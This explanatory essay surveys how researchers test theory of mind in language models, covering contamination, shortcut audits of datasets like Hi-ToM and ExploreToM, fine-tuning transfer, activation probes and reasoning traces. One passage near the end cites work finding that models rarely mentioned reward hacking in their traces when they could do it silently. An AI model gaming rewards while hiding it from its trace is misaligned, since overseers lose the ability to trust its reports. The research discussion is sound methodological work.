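Language models make it harder to know how far a test is from the training data, because their training text is vast and often secret. An early dispute showed that a new story can be a misleading test of generalisation.

In February 2023 Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 had solved 93 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks. The stories were new, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Later that month, Ullman published versions with small changes that should have altered the answers. In one of Kosinski's stories, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. The model gave the usual ending to a familiar plot, even though the details were new.

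The 2024 journal version of Kosinski's paper used stricter controls. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight stories right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, and the GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93 per cent on the earlier version solved 20 per cent.

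The two GPT-3.5 scores aren't directly comparable, because the eight-story rule requires a model to get all eight stories right to pass a task. A model with an independent 82 per cent chance of getting each story right would pass only 20 per cent of the tasks (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20). Still, much of the original success evidently disappeared when the controls were added, so Ullman was right about that model, though his result is weak evidence about later ones.

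### What a fresh story can and can't fix

Once researchers publish a test, its stories and answers can end up in training data. A model may then answer correctly because it saw the answer in training, a problem called contamination. If the training data is public, outsiders can search it for distinctive phrases from the test, as Ackerman did, but such a search will miss the same plot told in different words.

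Newly written stories prevent a model from recalling the exact answer, but a Sally-Anne plot will still be familiar because it appears in many textbooks and articles. If the old and new stories come from the same template, any shortcut in the template will work on both. The new stories stay unseen only until somebody publishes them or sends them to a company that trains on its users' conversations.

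Another approach is to control the training text. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) collects tasks from developmental psychology for "baby language models", which learn from the kind of language that young children hear. Researchers can leave stories about false beliefs out of such a model's training text to see what it can learn without them. The results might not apply to a commercial assistant trained on most of the public internet.

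### What language statistics explain

Kosinski thought that predicting human writing might be enough to produce theory of mind. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined this idea with 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They used 12 Sally-Anne scenarios in 16 versions each. In half of the 192 passages, the character sees somebody move the object, and in the other half she doesn't. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings:

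log odds = log(probability of the first location) − log(probability of the new location)

A positive value means the model gives a higher probability to the place where the character left the object. If it gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log odds are about 1.1, using natural logarithms. A model that takes account of what the character saw should have higher log odds when she missed the move than when she saw it.

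Only 14 of the 41 models showed a reliable difference of this kind. The models were right 56.4 per cent of the time on average, and the best reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict 613 people's answers from each model's log odds. For every model, the predictions improved when the researchers added whether the character had seen the move. The patterns these models had learned from text therefore didn't fully account for how people used that information.

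Like people, the models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of the effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. As Kosinski pointed out, mentioning a belief hints that it is wrong. A model could learn this association from text without working out what John saw. A test that uses only "thinks" can therefore overstate how well a model handles false beliefs and understate how well it handles true ones.

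The study tested only open-weight models of moderate size, so it can't show what the strongest models do. Its passages have been public since 2023, and four of the five model families date from 2024, so some of the models may have seen the passages in training. That would make their modest scores even less impressive.

### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

A training set can also allow a model to succeed by a rule that has nothing to do with minds. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, developed an audit to find such rules. They give a language model a small sample of questions with answers and ask it to suggest shortcuts, such as "choose the last container mentioned". They turn each suggestion into a simple program and try it on other questions from the dataset. The accuracy of a rule *h* is:

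A(*h*) = questions that the rule answers correctly ÷ all questions tried

The first check compares A(*h*), the score from using a rule *h*, with A₀, the score from guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The rule counts as a shortcut if A(*h*) − A₀ is at least 0.2 and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05). A second check measures how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predict which option is correct.

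The audit found shortcuts in four of eight datasets. The clearest was in Hi-ToM, a set of template stories with nested questions, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Answering properly requires a model to consider what all three people saw and what each knows about the others. With the shortcut, a model can ignore Emma and Jack and give the location of the beans when Nathan left. This answer is right for 95 per cent of all questions and 99 per cent of the most deeply nested ones. Hi-ToM has 15 answer options, so guessing would score about 7 per cent.

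In ExploreToM, another set of stories, two rules together answer about 87 per cent of the questions correctly. For questions about rooms, which make up 58 per cent of the dataset, naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98 per cent of the time. For the other 42 per cent, which are about containers, naming the last container mentioned is right 72 per cent of the time.

The evidence against ToMi is weaker. One of its two supposed shortcuts, giving the object's final location when asked where it "really" is, is the correct way to answer that question, which is included to check that the model followed the story. A tester should therefore audit the belief questions separately.

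Zhong and colleagues' audit found no shortcut in the other four datasets, but calling them "shortcut-free", as the researchers do, is too strong. They acknowledge that the audit may have missed some shortcuts, and a rule that beats guessing by 15 points would fall below their threshold.

### What carries over after post-training

To see how shortcuts affect learning, Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on ExploreToM and then tested it on Hi-ToM. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

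| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers to imitate | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reward for correct answers, with a reasoning trace | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reward for correct answers, without a trace | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods brought the model's score to about 95 per cent on ExploreToM but lowered it on Hi-ToM. Somebody who saw only the ExploreToM scores might have concluded that the model had nearly mastered theory of mind.

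Hi-ToM is a poor choice for the second test, though, because a model that picked up the rule about the first person leaving could score very well without reasoning any better. The drop shows that what the model learned from ExploreToM didn't suit Hi-ToM, but it can't show how much reasoning about minds the model gained or lost.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, had already found a similar failure with the same model. They trained seven versions of it, rewarding each for correct answers on a different mixture of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, and used OpenToM as a held-out test. The untrained model scored 59.2 per cent on OpenToM when it reasoned before answering, and the trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent.

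The gains from training did not carry over to a different form of question. Training on FANToM's two-option belief questions raised the model's score on them from 27.0 to 91.5 per cent. But its score on questions that asked it to list everyone who knew something in the same kind of conversation fell slightly, from 43.0 to 40.9 per cent.

Sarangi and Salam trained a model on questions with up to three levels of nesting, and its score on Hi-ToM's four-level questions rose from 34.2 to 94.2 per cent. However, it scored only 73.3 per cent on the simplest questions. Reasoning about nested beliefs should get harder with each level, so they suspected that the model had found a pattern in the templates. The shortcut that Zhong and colleagues later identified is a good candidate for this pattern, because it also works best on the most deeply nested questions.

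Zhong and colleagues got better results from OpenToM, one of the datasets in which they had found no shortcut. Reward training with a reasoning trace raised the model's score there from 46.4 to 89.1 per cent. When they trained it only on simple belief questions, its score on nested ones rose from 45.7 to 74.3 per cent. They also changed a word or two in each test story to change the right answer, such as by replacing "like" with "dislike". The model scored 81.2 per cent on the altered stories, so it got at least 79 per cent of the stories it had originally answered correctly right in both versions. The score of a model trained only to imitate correct answers fell from 83.1 to 66.0 per cent.

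The gains were smaller on other datasets. Reward training on OpenToM raised the score on ToMATO, a set of conversations, from 67.5 to 70.4 per cent. The score on ExploreToM rose from 62.0 to 71.0 per cent, but that gain is harder to interpret because ExploreToM has known shortcuts. The best evidence of transfer is therefore the gain of about three points on ToMATO.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the disagreement in this field largely to the choice of datasets. That is plausible, since their audit found shortcuts in all three datasets that Sarangi and Salam used for training. But the two studies also differed in the amount of training data, the learning method and the held-out tests. A fairer comparison would train the same model in the same way on each dataset, then test every version on a third dataset in which the audit found no shortcuts.

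Both studies also trained and tested the model on explicit tasks about the stories, mostly questions about what someone believes or feels. Even perfect transfer from OpenToM to ToMATO would therefore be evidence only of prompted theory of mind.

### A procedure for splitting the cases

A tester who controls the training can use the following procedure:

1. **Write down the claim.** "The assistant notices when people have missed a change" needs a different test from "the assistant notices when people are mistaken". List the features that should make no difference, such as names, subjects and the form of the request.
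2. **Split by template, not by individual story.** Standoff's 47,040 trials come from only 296 sequences of events. A random split would put almost identical trials on both sides.
3. **Audit the training and test cases.** Look for simple rules that work on both, and rewrite the cases or balance the answers until the rules fail.
4. **Leave out whole kinds of case.** Set aside one kind, such as false rumours, and train on the rest. Then repeat with a different kind left out, keeping the amount of training the same.
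5. **Set aside matching cases without a mind.** If the assistant also fails to notice an outdated door sign in an unfamiliar kind of story, the problem may be the story rather than the reader's belief.
6. **Test the untrained system on everything.** A score of 60 per cent after training means little if the system scored 59 before it.
7. **Remove the question from the final test.** If the training asked about beliefs, the held-out test for spontaneous use should contain only an ordinary request.

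The tester also needs separate cases for choosing which version of the system to keep. Suppose a developer trains 20 models and tries them all on the same 100 cases, and each model would be right 60 per cent of the time in the long run. The best will typically score about 69 per cent, but the extra nine points are luck, and it should score about 60 per cent on 100 new cases. Choosing the best of 20 prompts or 20 ways of scoring the replies inflates the result in the same way.

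A developer who keeps the version of a model that does best on false rumours has used false rumours to shape the system, even if none appeared in training. This weakens the claim that they were a new kind of case. Michelson and colleagues avoided this problem in their modular study by training 20 versions of each network and keeping the three with the lowest error on cases set aside from the training data, so the withheld kinds played no part in the choice. However, the version that does best on familiar kinds of case may not generalise best.

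A developer who wants to select for generalisation needs to withhold two kinds of case from training, one for choosing between versions and one for the final test. For the office assistant, the developer could train on missed room changes, choose between versions by how they handle missed deadlines, and then run the final test once, on false rumours. If the developer adjusts the training after a disappointing result, the next final test needs another kind of case.

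## Checking what produced the behaviour

An office assistant that handles false rumours correctly may have worked out what each person believed, or it may have followed a rule about what people had seen, read or heard. Adding test cases can sometimes show which it did. When no test case can distinguish the two, the only remaining evidence is inside the model.

### The line-of-sight rule

Researchers who study animals have debated this problem for decades. In 2007 Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that no experiment had yet shown that any animal reasons about mental states. In the food competition between chimpanzees, a subordinate that leaves food alone after its rival watched somebody hide it may understand that the rival knows where the food is. But it may only have a rule that a rival who was facing the food will go and get it.

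The rule uses only what the subordinate can observe. An animal that attributes knowledge to its rival has to infer it from the same observations, since it can't see knowledge directly. Adding "and so the rival knows" to the rule therefore doesn't change what the animal does.

A well-chosen extra case can still show that a subject is following a particular rule. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2015) describes a 1990 experiment in which one trainer was in the room when food was put under one of four cups, and another came in afterwards. Each then pointed at a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to follow the trainer who had been there. They might have understood that this trainer had seen the food, or they might have learned to trust whoever had been in the room at the time.

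Povinelli's group then kept both trainers in the room but put a bag over one trainer's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees favoured the trainer without the bag, but in the first five they chose at chance, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test. This is another reason to test a language model on each case in a separate conversation and to give no feedback.

### Which new scene separates the explanations

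Suppose Marta's assistant warns her about room 9 if she was on a flight when the booking changed, but not if she was in the office and agreed to the move. It may be responding to what she believes, or it may warn anyone who was travelling when a booking changed. The table shows what each explanation predicts in two new scenes.

| New scene | If it follows the travel rule | If it responds to her belief |
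|---|---|---|
| Marta read about the move during her flight | It warns her | It doesn't |
| Marta was in the office, but nobody told her | It doesn't warn her | It does |

An assistant that gets both scenes right isn't using the travel rule. It could be using a better rule, such as "warn anyone who hasn't opened a notice of the change". To check, the tester could have Marta open the notice and then have a colleague tell her, wrongly, that the move is off. An assistant following the new rule wouldn't warn her, although she now expects the meeting to be in room 4.

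A sceptic can then add rumours to the rule, and keep extending it until it covers every event that could affect what Marta believes about the room. In every possible scene, the rule then gives the same result as reasoning about her belief, so no test of behaviour can tell the two apart.

Heyes objects to how freely researchers invent such rules, a practice she describes as "limited by imagination rather than evidence". She prefers alternatives based on what experiments have established about learning and attention. By that standard, the travel rule is a serious alternative if travellers were the only people in the assistant's training who missed changes. A rule with a dozen exceptions that nobody has reason to expect is much weaker.

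The psychologist Andrew Whiten suggested that attributing knowledge to others lets an animal connect what it observes with what it does using fewer links than separate rules would need. Suppose there are ten ways for Marta to miss a room change and ten things the assistant should do differently if she has. Separate rules would need 100 links, while a single record that Marta expects room 4 would need ten links in and ten out. If Marta then misses a change in a new way and the assistant adjusts all ten actions at once, that is evidence for the single record.

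Heyes replies that an animal might do this because the new situation looks like an old one, or because the two have often occurred together in its experience. These explanations are harder to rule out for a language model, whose training data describes almost every ordinary way of missing a message.

### Barriers that look the same

The goggles test, which Heyes proposed in 1998, is meant to remove all the observable cues. The subject learns from its own experience whether it can see through something, then watches another individual use an object that looks identical. The study in which infants tried on blindfolds was one version.

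Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, ran another with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first met a white cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through at close range. The two kinds looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched one film, in which a man saw an object go into a box and hid behind such a barrier while somebody moved the object to another box and then took it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, the researchers compared how long each ape looked at them:

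bias = (time on the original box − time on the other box) ÷ total time on both

Only 30 apes looked at either box. Those that had experienced the opaque barrier favoured the original box, as if they expected the man to search there, while the others showed no preference. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the groups did not clearly differ in their first looks. Correcting for the use of two measures would put the p-value just above the usual threshold, so the evidence is only suggestive. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result from a similar test.

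As with the blindfolds, the simple rule that people search where they last saw something can't explain the difference between the groups. Kano and colleagues concede that a revised rule could explain it. The apes might have learned which barrier blocks a person's view, then expected the man to search where he last had a clear view of the object.

A tester could do something similar with Marta's assistant by inventing two inbox settings, "amber" and "slate". The assistant first sends itself test messages and finds that one setting silently deletes calendar notices. The setting that deletes them is amber in half of the runs and slate in the other half. In the scene that follows, the assistant learns only that Marta's inbox is set to amber. If it warns her mainly when amber deletes notices, no rule about travel or absence can explain the warnings, though a rule about whether a notice arrived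 still could.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers for each word or word fragment. These numbers are called activations, and they determine what the model writes next. Researchers can record them while the model reads a scene with no question about belief, then look for information about what a character believes. For the assistant, the procedure could run as follows:

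1. Write many pairs of scenes in which a character either missed a change or knows about it. End each with an ordinary request, such as Marta's for a checklist.
2. Record the activations at the same point each time, for example at the last word of the request.
3. Train a simple classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two kinds of scene apart. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the character is unaware.
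4. Try the probe on scenes with ways of missing a change that it hasn't met. Otherwise it may only have learned to detect flights.
5. Shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with being unaware, and let the model continue writing. Then repeat the test with a shift in the opposite direction.

The shift in the last step is a simple sum:

new activations = old activations + *s* × probe weights

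Here *s* sets the size of the shift, and a negative *s* reverses it.

The last step is necessary because a model may not use everything a probe can find. For example, a probe could probably tell from the activations whether Marta had flown to Spain, even though this doesn't affect her checklist. Labash and colleagues' decoder has the same limitation.

If shifting the activations towards "unaware" makes the assistant warn Marta when she already knows, the shift has affected behaviour. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. Shifting towards "unaware" also should not change the assistant's answer when Jonas asks where the meeting really is. If the answer does change, the probe may have detected the assistant's record of the room rather than of Marta's belief.

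A large shift can also push a model into a state it never reaches by itself. The tester should therefore remove the information too, by setting the probe's total to the same value in both kinds of scene. If the assistant then stops distinguishing between them, it was probably relying on that information.

### Two studies of belief inside language models

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang used probes of this kind to decode whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true to someone who knew all the facts. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes found changed how well the models answered theory-of-mind questions, which showed that these directions could affect the answers. The models were small and are now old.

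The researchers paired each story with a statement about a belief, and the probes read the activations after the model had processed both. They then used prompted tests to measure how shifting the activations affected the models. The study therefore doesn't show that the models represented beliefs without being prompted.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined the steps in more detail in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. Bob might fill a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied selected activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as their explanation predicted.

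They describe a procedure that they call a lookback:

1. While reading, the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, and stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the beer.
2. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink.
3. It uses that label to retrieve the word "beer".
4. If the story says that Carla can see what Bob does, the model forms another label that links them. It uses this label to add what Bob did to what Carla believes.

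The researchers changed particular activations and predicted the result, which is better evidence of a mechanism than a probe alone. But the first three steps aren't specific to beliefs, since a model could also use them to answer which drink Bob poured. The label linking Carla to what she can see is more interesting because it makes one character's beliefs depend on another's actions.

This study's prompts also pointed to belief, by telling the model to track what each character believed and ending with a question about a belief. The model processes text from left to right, so the instructions before the story can affect its activations during the story, but the question after it can't. A tester could remove the instructions and see whether the label linking Carla to Bob's action still forms. This would show whether the model records who saw what without being asked, but not whether it would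 use that record to help Carla.

A record of who saw what could also be part of a line-of-sight rule, so finding one doesn't settle the dispute with Penn and Povinelli. But it lets the researcher test Whiten's suggestion by changing the record directly and checking whether the assistant's warnings, its checklists and its answers about what Marta thinks all change together. If they do, a single record is controlling behaviours that would otherwise each need their own rule.

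### What a reasoning trace can show

A reasoning trace is much easier to examine than activations. If the assistant writes "Marta was on a plane, so she still expects room 4" while preparing her checklist, the trace shows that the model produced this thought unasked, but not that the thought led to the warning.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, report that traces sometimes set out each character's point of view although no instruction asked for this. In their example, Claude lists who believes what before it answers. The question, however, was whether Ama thought that Matthias believed Hannah liked him. A model could hardly start on such a question without mentioning beliefs, so the trace is poor evidence of spontaneous use.

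A model's trace can also attribute the wrong belief to a character. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then returns to the room, where he can see the flower on the suitcase. In its trace, Claude called this a "classic false belief task", noted that Adu didn't know about the move, and concluded that he would look on the chest. None of the five models tested got this story right.

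The researchers argue that the story is hard without a mental picture of the room. Claude may instead have recognised a familiar plot and given its usual ending, as an earlier model did with Ullman's transparent bag. Even if Claude did picture the room, the sentence about what Adu didn't know could have come from the plot rather than from working out what he could see.

Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards is even less reliable. In another story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained why Jake would believe the box held toys. That explanation can't describe what produced the first answer, because it supports a different one.

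A tester can conclude little from a trace that doesn't mention a belief. Ackerman's results suggest that some recent models can follow changes of belief without writing any trace. Some companies show only a summary of the trace, and de Haan and colleagues found that GPT-5's summaries often left out most of the reasoning. They also cite work by Yanda Chen and colleagues on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Models in that work rarely mentioned reward hacking in their traces when they could do it without writing anything down.

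This suggests that a trace is more informative when the model needs it to get the right answer. A tester with access to the full trace can check whether the model used it by editing it. They could replace "she still expects room 4" with "she already knows about room 9", then let the model continue. If the warning disappears, the model was using what it had written. If the model still warns her, something else in the scene was probably enough to produce the warning.

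### Two studies that disagree about reasoning

If models used their reasoning traces to work out what people believe, reasoning should usually improve their scores. Two studies from early 2026 reached different conclusions. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already have found. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Nanxu Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage and sometimes did worse.

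The clearest comparison in the first study used stories with small changes that should alter the answer. Claude averaged 71 per cent across the 14 items with reasoning and 50 per cent without. On Sally-Anne stories it scored 100 per cent with and without reasoning, so reasoning could not raise its score. With so few items, these results give modest support to the idea that reasoning helps when the wording is misleading.

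The researchers also reanalysed published scores on a reworded version of ToMi. GPT-4o got 38.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, got all of them right. But when the character's belief was true, o1-preview scored only 36 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent for GPT-4o, apparently because it treated characters as mistaken too often. Its lead was 61.5 points on the false-belief questions but only 8.5 points on the two kinds of question together.

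Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three sets of questions. Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models from the same family on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, which uses stories about nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 got 83.8 per cent right at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 per cent at its highest.

They then removed the answer options from Hi-ToM, so the models had to name the container themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

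| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 54.9 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 55.7 | 51.0 |

An open-ended question is normally harder because the model can't guess from a list of options. Gong and colleagues conclude that the options led reasoning models to look for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. Their example traces fit this explanation, as does a further experiment in which hiding the options until a model had finished reasoning also raised scores on Hi-ToM.

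Some of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM may simply have been replies that ran out of space. Where they could, the researchers limited each reply to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and the model's errors were concentrated between about 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Removing the options could have helped by shortening the reasoning, and so could the study's method of stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer. Repeating the tests with a much higher limit would show whether the limit caused these errors.

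Hi-ToM also contains the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues' audit found, so a model that reasons carefully about every character might score lower than one that takes the shortcut. So a change in score from reasoning or from removing options doesn't show whether the model reasoned about minds. Both studies used prompted tests, so neither shows whether reasoning makes a model more likely to consider someone's belief without being asked.

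### Whether the mechanism matters

Riemer and colleagues argue that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, regardless of the method. They would require an explicit model of other minds only if it allowed some behaviour that other methods couldn't produce. They point out that reinforcement learning methods with and without an explicit model can represent the same strategies. On this view, an assistant that always treats Marta correctly has the ability, however it works internally.

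Two systems that could represent the same strategy may not both learn it from the same limited training. Somebody who had found that the network in Standoff only checked whether an opponent was present could have predicted its failures when the opponent was mistaken. Riemer and colleagues' criticism of existing tests also depends on how the behaviour is produced. They say that people usually act on their predictions about others, while a language model's predictions may have no connection to its moves.

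In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman trace part of the disagreement over whether these models have theory of mind to different ideas of what a model should match. Some researchers want it to behave as people do, while others want it to use the same kind of computation. A model could behave like a person but compute differently, so a high score won't settle the argument until researchers agree on what they are testing.

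Heyes favours a position between simple rules and a full theory of mind. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose that animals, infants and sometimes adults may track only where each individual last came across an object. This is enough to predict behaviour in Sally-Anne stories without representing a belief as such, but it should fail when someone is mistaken about what a thing is. For example, Marta might know that the client meeting is in room 9 but not realise that the "budget review" in her calendar is the same meeting. An assistant that records only which room she last saw for each meeting would miss her mistake.

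How much the mechanism matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether the assistant warns its staff about missed changes needs a good sample of its own cases. If the travel rule works on them, the company may not care that it is a rule. A developer who claims that the assistant will also cope with untested situations needs results from withheld kinds of case, and evidence about the mechanism would help predict where the assistant will fail.

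Accurate warnings aren't enough to show that the assistant spontaneously takes account of what Marta believes. The tester also has to compare matched scenes and exclude the simpler rules that the assistant's training makes likely. The claim can be true even if the assistant doesn't compute her belief as a person would. To show that it does, the tester would need evidence of human-like patterns of error and similar internal steps.

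A model might also keep track of what people know without acting on it. It might register that Marta is mistaken and still send her only the checklist. That reply would look the same as one from a model that had never tracked what she knew, so only evidence from inside the model could support the claim that it had registered her mistake.
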